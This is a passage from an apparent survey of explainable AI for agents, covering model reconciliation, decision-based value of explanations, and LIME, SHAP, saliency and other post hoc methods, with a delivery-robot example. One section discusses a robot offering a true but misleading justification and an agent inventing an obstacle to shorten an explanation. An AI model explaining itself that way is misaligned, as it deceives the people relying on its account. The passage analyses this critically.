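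Halpern and Pearl also allow partial explanations. "Victoria went to the Canary Islands" does not fully explain her tan, because the islands might have been cloudy and she might have used a tanning salon. If, given the trip and the tan, the listener thinks it 90 percent likely that the islands were sunny, the explanation has a goodness of 0.9. Similarly, "the battery was low" has a goodness of 0.9 for the third listener if, given a low battery and a recharge, she thinks it 90 percent likely that the door was blocked. This figure uses her own estimate of how likely each state is, whereas the 75 percent guarantee discussed earlier gave every state equal weight.

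An extended version of the definition covers listeners who do not know the causal model. An explanation then consists of a fact and a statement about how causes work, but the fact must still be unknown to the listener. On a strict reading, nothing counts as an explanation for a dispatcher who knows all three facts about state 2 but not the rule that a blocked door overrides an urgent parcel. This looks like a slip in the wording, because the asbestos example includes such a listener.

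*Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024) notes that Halpern later changed the definition considerably. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) uses a version in which setting the explaining facts must produce the outcome in every context the listener considers. This is close to a sufficient reason, except that it has to guarantee the outcome only in states the listener has not ruled out.

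### Correcting her model

The listeners in the table have gaps in their knowledge but no false beliefs. A person puzzled by a robot often has a false belief, such as that the door is clear. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an explanation should correct such beliefs. It criticizes earlier planning programs for explaining their plans in terms of their own model of the world, and calls this kind of explanation a "soliloquy".

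The agent here is a planner. Its model contains the facts, the goal, and the requirements, effects and cost of each action, and the agent searches for the cheapest sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The person has her own version of this model. An explanation is a set of corrections to her version, each of which brings it closer to the agent's. It is complete if the agent's plan π is then a cheapest plan by her lights as well:

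C(π, M) = C*(M)

Here M is her corrected model, C(π, M) is the cost of the plan π in that model, and C*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in it. A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections that achieves this.

One example is Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm, which must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. To carry a block across a room, Fetch picks it up, tucks its arm, moves, and puts the block down. A person who thinks Fetch can move without any preparation will find the tucking pointless. The explanation only needs to correct this belief by telling them that Fetch must tuck its arm before it moves.

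This explanation is true but can fail later. Suppose the person learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, but still doesn't know that tucking lowers it. She now expects a separate crouching action, so the plan looks wrong to her again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a monotonic explanation as one that stays complete whatever further corrections she receives. For Fetch, the smallest one states that tucking lowers the torso and that moving requires a lowered torso.

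The longer explanation doesn't mention that moving requires a tucked arm, so if crouching costs the same as tucking, the listener will think that Fetch could just as well have crouched. The plan still counts as explained because no other plan has a lower cost, even though the listener hasn't learned why Fetch tucked its arm rather than crouching.

The delivery robot follows a policy rather than making plans, but the idea still applies if we require the corrected beliefs to lead the listener to the action the robot took. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on this approach, allows for other measures of what a person expects. We assume that the four listeners below know the policy but have false beliefs about state 2, where the battery is low, the parcel is urgent and the door is blocked. They all expect the robot to deliver.

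| What she believes | Smallest correction |
|---|---|
| Low, urgent, clear | The door is blocked |
| Full, urgent, blocked | The battery is low |
| Full, urgent, clear | The battery is low and the door is blocked |
| Full, not urgent, clear | The battery is low |

The listener in the last row is wrong about everything, yet she gets a shorter explanation than the listener above her, who is right about the parcel. The shorter explanation is enough only because she falsely believes that the parcel can wait. Once she learns that it is urgent, she will expect a delivery again. The smallest monotonic explanation for her is "low and blocked", which is the sufficient reason.

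Monotonic explanations are longer and take longer to find. Chakraborti and colleagues tried both kinds on four block-stacking problems, after making ten random changes to the listener's model. The minimally complete explanations contained two or three corrections and took between 12 and 127 seconds to find, while the monotonic ones contained three to five and took between 305 and 1,101 seconds. Even the shorter kind took much longer to find as the models diverged. For one problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

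Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the approach on people in a follow-up with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In their search-and-rescue scenario, rubble had made the commander's map out of date. In the first study, 22 people played the robot and explained its routes by marking corrections on the commander's map. Twelve had to show that each route was valid and the best available, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. People can evidently find minimally complete explanations when asked to, but the study doesn't show that they prefer them.

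Some explainers left out corrections that the commander could make for herself. For example, if she sees the robot drive through a corridor she thought was blocked, she can conclude that the corridor is clear. Halpern and Pearl's listener needed no explanation because of the same kind of inference.

In the second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's routes were the best possible. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues report that people who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly judged correctly. They do not report how well people judged without one, so the result cannot show how much the explanations helped. The researchers had also drawn the commanders' maps, so they knew exactly which corrections each person needed.

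### What an explanation is worth for a decision

Some of the routes in the second study were the best ones on the commander's map. By the definition, these needed no explanation, but people still asked for one about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues put this down partly to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and partly to the effort of working out the best route. In their theory, the listener plans as well as the robot does. Halpern and Pearl similarly assume a listener who sees everything that follows from what she knows, but a real person may have all the facts and still not see what they imply.

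Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, build their account around this limitation. They value an explanation by how much it improves a decision. To apply the account, somebody must specify the possible actions, the possible states of the world, a score for each action in each state, and how often each state occurs together with each piece of evidence. The benchmark is an ideal reasoner who knows all these frequencies and always picks the action with the highest expected score. If V is the evidence she sees, her average score is:

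R(V) = average over v of max over a of E[score(a, s) | V = v]

A decision-maker with no evidence chooses the best single action for all cases, and her score is R(∅). Guo and colleagues define three values in terms of such scores. In their definitions, X is everything known about the case, and A is the decision a person makes without the explanation.

| Value | Definition | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
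| Theoretical | R(X) − R(∅) | How much the facts of the case could improve the decision at best |
| Human-complementary | R(X) − R(A) | How much of that people's unaided decisions do not already capture |
| Behavioural | People's average score with the explanation, minus their score without it | How much the explanation changes what people achieve |

The explanation itself does not appear in the first two definitions. This follows from their main theorem. Let Ŷ be the model's prediction and Z an explanation computed from X and Ŷ. Then:

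R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The ideal reasoner can compute Z herself, so receiving it gives her nothing new. The proof uses a theorem of David Blackwell's, which says that if evidence A can be produced from evidence B without knowing anything more about the true state, A cannot support better decisions than B. Z can be produced from X and Ŷ, so adding it cannot improve her decisions, and she can ignore it, so adding it cannot make them worse. The two sides of the equation are therefore equal.

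Such an explanation can therefore help only if people make imperfect use of the information they have. Guo and colleagues describe two ways it can help. A person may extract only part of the information in a case, and the explanation may make the rest easier to extract. Or she may interpret the evidence correctly but choose badly, and the explanation may help her judge when to rely on the model's prediction. In both cases, she needs some prior knowledge of how the facts or the predictions relate to the truth, unless the explanation directly states something like the probability that the prediction is right.

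The theorem assumes that the input and the prediction determine the explanation, which limits how far it applies to autonomous agents. The assumption holds if the listener's question is about the patient or the parcel. An engineer may instead want to know whether she has the door-first robot or the label-first one. However well she reasons, she cannot work this out from the input and the action, but she can learn it from a faithful report of the order of the checks. So the theorem does not apply to her, and the explanation is valuable even to an ideal reasoner.

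### The biopsy example

Guo and colleagues illustrate the values with a physician deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Doing nothing scores 0.5 either way, so a biopsy is the better choice when the probability of disease is above 0.5.

Suppose, for example, that 40 percent of patients have the disease. Without further evidence, ordering a biopsy for everyone scores 0.4 on average and ordering none scores 0.5, so R(∅) is 0.5. Now suppose an X-ray divides the patients into two equal groups, with the disease present in 70 percent of one and 10 percent of the other. The ideal reasoner orders biopsies only for the first group and scores 0.7 there and 0.5 in the other, an average of 0.6. The theoretical value is therefore 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1.

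If physicians already order biopsies for exactly the first group, R(A) is also 0.6 and the human-complementary value is zero. If they decide by coin toss, the complementary value is 0.1. The value is also zero if they order biopsies for exactly the wrong group, because an ideal reasoner who saw their decisions could reverse them. A good explanation might still help those physicians a great deal. A low complementary value therefore shows that people's decisions already contain the information, but not that people use it well.

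For the real calculation, Guo and colleagues used hospital records and chest X-rays, and substituted heart dysfunction, as indicated by blood tests, for the disease. The theoretical value was about 0.12, or roughly 25 percent of the score without evidence, so R(∅) is about 0.5, the score for never ordering a biopsy, and R(X) is about 0.62. The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, so the human decisions contained almost none of the available information.

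They then asked how much an ideal reasoner could learn from each of four kinds of explanation without seeing the case. Two scored the importance of parts of the X-ray, and the other two showed a similar patient for whom the model had made either the same prediction or a different one. The similar patients were more informative than the scores, but all four fell well short of 0.12. To reach 0.12, a physician would have to use the explanation to get more out of the X-ray.

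No physicians took part. Guo and colleagues derived the "human" decisions by applying a rule to written reports from radiologists who had not been deciding about biopsies. The example therefore has no behavioural value, and its complementary value describes that rule as much as it describes any physician.

The behavioural values come from a reanalysis of earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and highlighting random words raised it by 7, with overlapping margins of error. Random highlights contain no information about the model, so at least some of the benefit probably came from something other than learning how the model worked.

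In experiments on whether product reviews were positive, the effects of explanations ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. Guo and colleagues argue that their method would have predicted this, because the explanations contained almost no useful information that people's own decisions lacked.

### Guessing what the listener believes

The definitions of Halpern and Pearl and of Chakraborti and colleagues require someone to supply a description of the listener's beliefs. If a robot wrongly assumes that the listener knows about the battery, it will mention only the door, and a computer will still confirm that the explanation is correct because it checks against the assumed beliefs. Chakraborti and colleagues admit in their first paper that a robot would have to learn the person's model, but for simplicity they assume that it already has one. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability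 and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls this assumption unrealistic for robots that assist people at home, because few people would want to spell out their whole picture of the world.

An agent that is unsure what its listener knows can give an explanation that works for several possible listeners at once. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a method that does this for a set of possible models. In state 2, a robot that can't tell whether an observer is missing the fact about the door or the one about the battery can mention both. She then hears one fact she already knew, which does little harm here. As the robot's uncertainty about her grows, the explanation approaches a sufficient reason, so a sufficient reason is a sensible choice for an agent that knows nothing about its audience.

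A second reply is to find out more about her. The assistive-robot system uses a language model to predict, from a person's question and the robot's data, where her beliefs differ from the robot's. This avoids writing down her entire model, but the prediction is also a guess. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a dialogue in which either side can correct the other, since the robot may be wrong. For example, its sensor may report that a door is blocked when she has just walked through it. A third option is to work from the question she asks. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), a person's contrastive question adds a constraint to the planning problem, much as the question about Zelda's day off did for the nurse schedule.

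Even a perfect description of the listener's beliefs may not determine which explanation to give. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) points out that several corrections to those beliefs can be equally small, and cites evidence that people value some of them more than others.

Guo and colleagues have people make the decision without an explanation and treat the result as a summary of what those people know, so they don't need to describe anyone's beliefs. The result is easier to observe than beliefs are, but it describes a group rather than an individual, and only for one task.

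### Choosing the task in advance

An explanation has a decision-based value only once someone has specified the decision it should inform. A bank customer may use the same explanation to find an error or to decide whether to reapply or complain, and it may be excellent for one of these purposes and useless for another.

Guo and colleagues partly address cases where the scores are uncertain. For example, physicians may regard a missed disease as worse in a young patient than in an old one, which changes the probability of disease at which a biopsy becomes worthwhile. An evaluator can calculate the value of an explanation at every such threshold and report the worst case. If one explanation does at least as well as another at every threshold, it is at least as informative for any scoring of that question. Often neither does better throughout, so the evaluator has to decide which thresholds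 matter. She must also exclude the extremes. A physician who would order a biopsy on the faintest suspicion gains nothing from any evidence, so including that threshold would always make the worst case zero.

This covers different scores for the same question, but not different questions. No way of scoring biopsies will measure whether an explanation helps a patient find out if the model used her age. Defenders can reply that every explanation serves some purpose, and that a standard that names no purpose hides the choice of purpose. This is a fair objection to ranking explanations by a single score. It is weaker against sufficient reasons, which guarantee something definite about the decision however the listener wants to use the explanation.

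### True answers that mislead

All three accounts justify leaving things out. Chakraborti and colleagues defend this by noting that doctors tell patients less than they tell colleagues, and that schools teach Newton's physics before Einstein's. But a selection of true facts can still mislead the listener.

*Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021) describes a robot that breaks a cup, buys a new one, and explains that the old cup was dirty. If the old cup really was dirty, Halpern and Pearl's definition still excludes the explanation, because the dirt did not cause the purchase, but model reconciliation may allow it. If the owner agrees that a dirty cup needs replacing, this true correction to her beliefs makes the purchase look right to her, which is all that model reconciliation requires. In this respect, a reconciling explanation is closer to a justification than to an account of what produced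 the decision.

Chakraborti and colleagues exclude outright falsehoods by requiring every correction to agree with the agent's own model. They note that dropping this rule would let an agent deceive people. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018) observes that dropping it would also shorten some explanations. To explain a roundabout route truthfully, a rescuer may have to mention every pile of rubble that blocks the direct one, when a single invented obstacle would satisfy a teammate. A standard that favors short explanations therefore needs a separate rule that they be true.

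Monotonic explanations prevent misleading selection that relies on a listener's false beliefs, but they do not protect the technician who started to repair a wheel in state 1. Suppose he wrongly believed that the battery was full and rightly believed that the parcel could wait. "The battery is low" is then a complete and monotonic explanation for him. No further correction can overturn it, because he is right about everything else it depends on. But he doesn't learn that the robot's decision also depends on the parcel, so the robot can still drive off while he is working on it.

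Leaving out what a listener already knows can thus hide its relevance. The sufficient reason "low and not urgent" repeats something the technician knew, but repeating it would have warned him to watch for new parcels. Guo and colleagues could handle his case by using "is it safe to start the repair?" as the decision and testing which explanation leads technicians to answer it correctly. The shorter explanation would probably do badly, but an evaluator would find that out only if they had thought of the repair beforehand.

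## Post hoc methods under each standard

Engineers usually explain a learned policy with a post hoc method rather than by computing sufficient reasons or listing arguments. These methods raise the first main dispute between the standards, which is whether an explanation must report what actually produced the decision. Strict faithfulness requires this. A sufficient reason only has to fit the policy's choices, whatever happens inside the agent, and a defended argument can justify a decision it did not cause. Miller would even accept a less likely cause if it helped win someone's trust.

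Most post hoc methods also approximate the policy, replacing it with a simpler one or with its average behaviour, so somebody has to check that the explanation still fits the original.

### Scoring each feature

Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME) imitates a policy around a single state. It alters the state at random, records what the policy does in each altered version, and gives more weight to the versions closest to the original. It then fits a simple model to these results. Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, writes the aim as a formula, which in slightly different notation is:

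explanation = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, w) + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model and G is a family of readable models. L measures how badly g imitates f, with each altered state weighted by w, and Ω penalises complexity. Often g is a linear model, and its coefficients are the explanation.

The delivery robot has so few states that we can use all eight instead of a random sample. Suppose we score recharging as 1 and delivering as 0, and fit a linear model around state 2, where the battery is low, the parcel urgent and the door blocked. The coefficients depend on how quickly the weights fall with distance:

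| Weighting | Battery low | Door blocked | Parcel urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight states count equally | +0.75 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Each changed feature cuts a state's weight to a ninth | +0.91 | +0.81 | −0.09 |

The door matters a third as much as the battery in the first row and nearly as much in the second. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, the coefficients approach 1, 1 and 0, which matches the decision-changing sets for state 2. A user who sees only one row can't tell how much of the row's values comes from the robot and how much from the weighting.

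A narrow neighbourhood isn't always better. In state 1, where the parcel can wait, the narrower weighting gives 0.99 to the battery but only 0.09 each to the parcel and the door, because if either of those changes, the robot still has another reason to recharge. The resulting explanation is close to "the battery was low", which misled the technician.

Logicians also have a local method. Marques-Silva describes sufficient reasons that hold only within a set distance of the original state. Solvers can find these reasons for larger networks than before. In state 1, a low battery does guarantee recharging if at most one other fact changes. The technician would have been warned if the explanation had included that limit, since the robot drove off after two facts had changed.

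SHAP, the other widely used scoring method, divides up the difference between the policy's output in one state and its average output. It uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley proposed in the 1950s for sharing a team's earnings among its members. Here the features are the team. For any set S of features, let v(S) be the average output over all states that match the current one on S. With n features, the value of feature i is:

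φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The factor with the factorials has a simple meaning. Imagine learning the facts about the state one at a time, in every possible order. A feature's value is the average amount by which learning it changes the expected output. If all eight states are equally likely, the averages for state 2 are:

| Facts known | Share of matching states in which the robot recharges |
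|---|---|
| None | 3/8 |
| Low | 3/4 |
| Urgent | 1/4 |
| Blocked | 1/2 |
| Low, urgent | 1/2 |
| Low, blocked | 1 |
| Urgent, blocked | 1/2 |
| Low, urgent, blocked | 1 |

The three facts can be learned in six orders. In two of them, the urgent parcel comes first, and the share falls from 3/8 to 1/4. In one, it comes after the battery and before the door, and the share falls from 3/4 to 1/2. In the other three, the blocked door comes before the parcel, and the parcel makes no difference. The average change over the six orders is −1/12. The same method gives +5/12 for the low battery and +7/24 for the blocked door. The three values and the baseline of 3/8 add up to 1, the robot's output in state 2.

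### What a SHAP value means

In state 2, urgency belongs to no sufficient reason and no decision-changing set, yet its SHAP value is not zero. Marques-Silva (2023) argues in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* that such scores mislead people about which features matter. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) describes a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature has the score with the largest absolute value.

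*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the opposite error can also occur, with a relevant feature receiving a value of exactly zero. An example from Marques-Silva has three inputs and a numerical output. In the case being explained, the first input alone fixes the output at 1/2, but its SHAP value is 0, while the two irrelevant inputs receive −1/16 and −1/4. Learning the first input lowers the expected output from 13/16 to 1/2 if no other input is known, but raises it from 1/4 to 1/2 if the third is already known. Over all the orders in which the inputs can be learned, these changes cancel out. The values are exact, so a better approximation would not fix the problem.

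One reply is that SHAP measures average effects. Across the eight states, the robot recharges in half of those where the parcel can wait and a quarter of those where it is urgent, so the minus sign reflects a real tendency of the policy. Shapley's axioms guarantee a value of zero only for a feature that never changes the average, and learning whether the parcel is urgent sometimes changes it.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects this reply. It notes that proponents had promised a score of zero for any feature with no influence on the prediction, and argues that scores with these flaws are unlikely to have any meaning that would not mislead decision-makers.

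The reply successfully defends the calculation but gives up the usual reading of the result. A dispatcher who takes −1/12 to mean that urgency counted against recharging that afternoon has misunderstood it, because the robot would have recharged with any parcel while the door was blocked. The value also depends on which states are common. If the door were blocked nine times out of ten, urgency's value in state 2 would shrink to −1/60, even though the policy and the state would be the same. An engineer studying how a fleet of robots responds to urgent parcels may want such an average, if the states used to compute it resemble those the fleet actually encounters.

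In the robot's argumentation framework, the blocked door defeats the argument for delivering the parcel, however urgent the parcel is. The three numbers make it seem instead that the battery and the door outweighed the parcel. Supporters of argumentation might still find the negative score useful, since an urgent parcel is an argument for delivering.

SHAP gives credit to both correct reasons in state 1 instead of choosing between them. The battery receives 11/24, and the parcel and the door receive 1/12 each. This treats both reasons fairly, but the listener has to work out that either reason would have been enough. Marques-Silva reports several proposals to compute importance from sufficient reasons instead, which could give zero to any feature that appears in no sufficient reason.

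### Pictures and examples

Many agents receive images rather than a short list of facts. For these, researchers often use saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that seem to matter most to the agent's choice. Saulières describes three ways to make them:

- Perturbation methods blur or hide part of the image and measure how much the agent's output changes.
- Gradient methods work backwards through the network to estimate how sensitive the chosen action is to each part of the image.
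- Attention methods display the weights that a component of the network assigns to different regions.

In one saliency map for the game *Ms. Pac-Man*, the character and the pills to her right stand out when the agent moves right, while the icon for a spare life does not. The map shows only where the important pixels are, so it can look like a sensible explanation without showing how the network used them. If the robot used a camera, a bright patch over the door would not show whether the network had detected the obstruction or used the door to work out its position. A logician could treat the patch as a candidate sufficient reason and test whether the action stays the same when everything outside the patch changes.

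A counterfactual state is a situation similar to the actual one in which the agent would have acted differently. For state 2, it could be the same scene with a clear door. Finding one is easy when the state is a list of facts, since one can search for a set of facts that would change the decision if altered. For images, some methods train a neural network to draw the altered scene. Saulières compares two such pictures for *Ms. Pac-Man*, which are meant to show when the agent would have moved left instead of right. In one, Ms. Pac-Man has disappeared. Even if the agent does choose "left" for that picture, a player cannot learn from it what would have had to be different in the game.

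Another method looks for counterfactual states that the agent could reach through its own actions, and shows the user how to reach them. This fits Miller's view well, because the user can name the action they expected. Under the logical standard, one genuine counterfactual state proves that the changed features can alter the decision, but not that each change was necessary.

Policy summaries show a user selected moments from an agent's past behaviour. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm uses the agent's Q-values to pick states where the choice of action matters greatly, and plays a short clip around each. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, picks more varied clips. The clips accurately record what the agent did, but viewers have to infer the reasons. If a summary of the delivery robot never shows a low battery together with an urgent parcel, viewers could easily conclude that the robot always recharges when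 its battery is low.

HIGHLIGHTS can also leave out clips of behavior that would surprise an observer. If the robot assigns similar values to both actions when its battery is full and the door is blocked, the algorithm will treat that state as unimportant, even though an observer who expects the robot to wait there would be wrong.

### Rewards and simpler policies

Reward decomposition splits an agent's reward into kinds that people can understand, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each. This supplies the names that the robot's sixteen numbers lack. Suppose the robot's values in state 2 were:

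| Kind of reward | Recharge | Deliver | Advantage of recharging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed deliveries | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| Running out of power | −1 | −7 | +6 |
| Late parcels | −6 | −4 | −2 |
| Total | −2 | −7 | +5 |

A reward difference explanation gives the whole last column. A minimal sufficient explanation gives only the fewest advantages needed to outweigh all the disadvantages. Here that is the lower risk of running out of power, because its advantage of 6 is more than the total disadvantage of 2. The explanation is contrastive and refers to purposes, so it suits the human-oriented view. It also reports numbers that determined the action, provided the agent chooses by adding them up.

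The method does not reveal which facts led the robot to predict that it would run out of power. The values may also be poor predictions, since a robot that had never encountered state 2 in training would produce an equally tidy table from its arbitrary initial values. Designers must usually separate the rewards before training, so the method is less purely post hoc than the others.

Distillation trains a decision tree to imitate the finished policy. Saulières counts 17 works that do this, which makes trees the most common surrogate for learned agents. Some keep the tree small by letting each branch test a weighted sum of features. One such tree had 1.1 percent as many parameters as the network it imitated, though a weighted sum can be hard to interpret. Others first convert the image into objects and their positions, so that a branch can test a character's position rather than a pixel's colour.

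A person can follow a distilled tree, and a computer can find exact sufficient reasons in it. But those reasons are guaranteed to hold only for the tree itself, as with the tree fitted to the zoo animals.

The table below compares the seven families. The argumentative column applies Dung's test of whether a claim survives the objections to it.

| Method | Logical standard | Argumentative standard | Human-oriented standard |
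|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | A clue to what can change the decision, with no guarantee | Considerations for and against, with no attacks between them | Short, but the listener has to supply the contrast |
| SHAP | Unacceptable as a guide to relevance | Considerations for and against, with no attacks between them | Someone must still select which scores to mention |
| Saliency map | A hypothesis to test | No claim to attack or defend | Shows where to look, but not why |
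| Counterfactual state | Valid if the state is possible and the action does change | Can support or refute an objection | Good if it matches the listener's foil |
| Policy summary | Valid for the moments shown | Examples without arguments | Helps people form expectations, but gives no reasons |
| Reward decomposition | Shows which value was higher, but not which facts guarantee it | Reasons and objections that outweigh rather than defeat each other | Good if the kinds of reward make sense to the listener |
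| Distilled tree | Guarantees about the tree only | Usable if someone turns its branches into arguments and attacks | Good if the path is short and the features familiar |

### Testing saliency maps on agents

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) began the best-known test of saliency maps on game-playing agents, *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, by surveying how researchers were using the maps. In 11 papers they found 46 claims about agents that relied on maps as evidence. In all 46, researchers took the bright areas to show what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence. Some were hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

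Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of this kind on agents trained to play the Atari games *Breakout* and *Amidar*. They changed the game itself rather than blurring pixels, using versions that let them move objects or edit the score.

In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. Many people believed that agents learned to aim for a tunnel, a gap through the wall that lets the ball reach the top rows. The map was bright at the tunnel, but the brightness changed when the researchers moved the tunnel sideways. When they mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together, the pattern on the map was not mirrored with them. They concluded that the agent had not learned to aim at tunnels in general.

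In *Amidar*, a maze game, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's character. The researchers froze the score, counted it down, reset it or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's rewards by different amounts, while the brightness of the score hardly changed. The correlation between changes in reward and brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27.

They also noticed that enemies seemed brighter when they were close to the player, as if the agent were watching for danger. Measurements over 1,000 frames did not support this impression, and moving the enemies closer or farther away had almost no effect on their brightness.

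These results are stronger evidence against people's interpretations than against the maps. A network might respond to a tunnel on the right but not to one on the left, and an accurate map should then change when the tunnel moves. The findings about the *Amidar* score are harder for defenders of the maps to explain, because similar maps accompanied quite different performance. The tests covered only two games and one training method, so they don't show how often such interpretations fail. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses by experiment.

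*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the maps more systematically, to measure patterns in what agents attend to. It cites a 2021 study in which agents' maps came to resemble human gaze as the agents got better at Atari games. The resemblance makes the maps more plausible, but an agent could attend to the same places as a person and use the information there differently.

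Explanation methods are hard to test on a trained network because nobody knows the correct explanation of its decisions. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that one group of researchers had verified its maps only in an experiment where the group had planted the decisive feature itself. Maier and colleagues want to test explanation methods on a system that is complex but fully understood. They rebuilt the Atari console in software so that gradient methods can run on it, and their versions match the reference emulator exactly on 64 games.

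An earlier experiment shows why this could be valuable. In 2017, Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a microprocessor of the kind used in the Atari. The methods found structure that looked meaningful but did not recover how the chip was organised. So far, Maier and colleagues have shown only that gradients on their console can be compared with its known workings. They have not tested maps of agents that learned to play, and knowing how the console works does not explain an agent's learned policy.

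### Tests that disagree

When researchers have no known correct explanation to compare against, they usually test whether an explanation's implications hold. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the common test for agents is to remove the pixels or states that an explanation marks as critical and measure how much the agent's performance drops. A larger drop counts as higher fidelity. The reverse test is to remove everything else, which should leave performance about the same.

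The removal test checks for something like a decision-changing set, while the reverse test checks for something like a sufficient reason, so an explanation can pass one and fail the other. In state 1, "battery low" passes the removal test because the robot would deliver if someone charged the battery, but it fails the reverse test because a low battery alone doesn't guarantee recharging. If the battery is full, the parcel urgent and the door clear, "battery full" passes the reverse test because it guarantees delivery, but it fails the removal test because the robot would still deliver this parcel on a low battery.

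*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) calls the two measures comprehensiveness and sufficiency. It adds a third, infidelity, which measures how well the scores predict changes in the model's output. Two of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, so a developer who reports only one has partly decided in advance what counts as faithful.

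Some tests are also too easy. One checks whether the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods designed to have this property, such as SHAP, pass trivially. The robot's three scores pass despite the −1/12 for urgency.

Removing information, for example by blurring the screen, can give the agent an input unlike anything it saw in training, so its response may reveal little about its normal decisions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore defines faithfulness by two conditions: the scores must predict the effects of changes to the input within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have covered changes of that kind. This definition is stricter than most earlier tests, and few existing agents would meet it unless their designers had planned for it.

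*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) adjusted 116 internal features of a language model, rather than its input, and compared the effects with the features' SHAP scores. The scores gave some indication of how much a feature mattered, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.28 in the two versions of the test, but they did not reliably indicate the direction of its effect. In the version that used a simple linear model, that model's own weights did better on direction, with a correlation of 0.41. The study did not involve an agent acting in an environment, but it is a reason for caution when interpreting the sign of a SHAP score.

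Reported fidelity can also be low in absolute terms. *xSRL* (2024) explains agents partly by estimating how risky each action is. In its best result for agents with added safety measures, these estimates had a normalised error of 33.2 percent relative to the agent's own values. Such a figure is hard to judge without results from another method, and comparisons are rare. Only 55 of the 238 works on explaining learned agents that Saulières reviewed compared their explanations with another method's.

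### Readable models or tested approximations

Because of these problems, some researchers would give up post hoc explanation and use only models that people can read. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) presents the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin as a leading critic. She argued in 2019 that post hoc methods cannot provide real understanding, because they only approximate what a model does and give no direct access to how it works. Later results support her concern. Oh cites a 2024 proof that popular scoring methods, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a neural network behaves. Galinkin concluded in 2022 that relying on such methods may be worse than not using them, partly because users trust them too readily.

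Oh's defence begins by distinguishing between understanding a model and understanding the thing it models. Suppose a network predicts a disease from blood tests, and a post hoc method gives a high score to one protein. A biologist can test in the laboratory whether the protein affects the disease. If it does, the explanation has led to knowledge about the disease, even if it described the network badly. Oh compares this to other simplifications in science, which can be useful without being completely true.

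The defence also relies on the view that a reliable process can justify a belief even if nobody can explain how the process works. On this view, a post hoc method becomes trustworthy through repeated testing and expert scrutiny. Until there is independent evidence, its results show only how something might work.

Oh limits the argument to models that scientists use to make predictions about nature, and assumes that these models are accurate, so the argument doesn't transfer easily to agents. Someone who asks why the robot recharged wants to know about the robot's policy, so there is no separate disease or protein to investigate. The defence fits the sepsis agent better. If a post hoc method suggested that the agent relied on a certain blood measurement, doctors could study whether that measurement matters for treatment. They would learn something about sepsis, though perhaps not why the agent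 chose a particular dose.

The demand for testing does carry over. An engineer can treat "the robot recharged because the door was blocked" as a hypothesis, clear the door and see whether the robot still recharges. Atrey and colleagues recommend the same approach for saliency maps. Supporters of a post hoc method for agents would need to show that its explanations usually pass such tests, including in situations unlike those that produced them, and that the remaining errors are harmless for the intended use. An average error of a few percent would do little to reassure a technician if the errors occur when a parcel arrives during a repair.

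Supporters of readable models first have to show that these models perform well enough. Saulières provides some evidence for small tasks, describing decision trees that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart and performed well compared with a neural network. On harder tasks, an engineer would have to compare the best readable policy with the best opaque one and decide whether any loss in performance is acceptable.

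Advocates of readable models have to show that these models give good explanations. Marques-Silva calls the assumption that they do one of the myths of explainable AI. The redundancy he points out in decision trees can occur even when an algorithm is designed to find optimal trees. Rule lists have a similar problem, because a rule applies only if no earlier rule does. When the delivery robot sets off with a full battery, it follows the rule "otherwise deliver", which doesn't explain the decision until someone works out why the recharging rule did not apply. These problems do not refute Rudin's argument, because a computer can extract exact reasons from a small tree or rule list, but being able to read a policy is only the first step towards explaining a decision.

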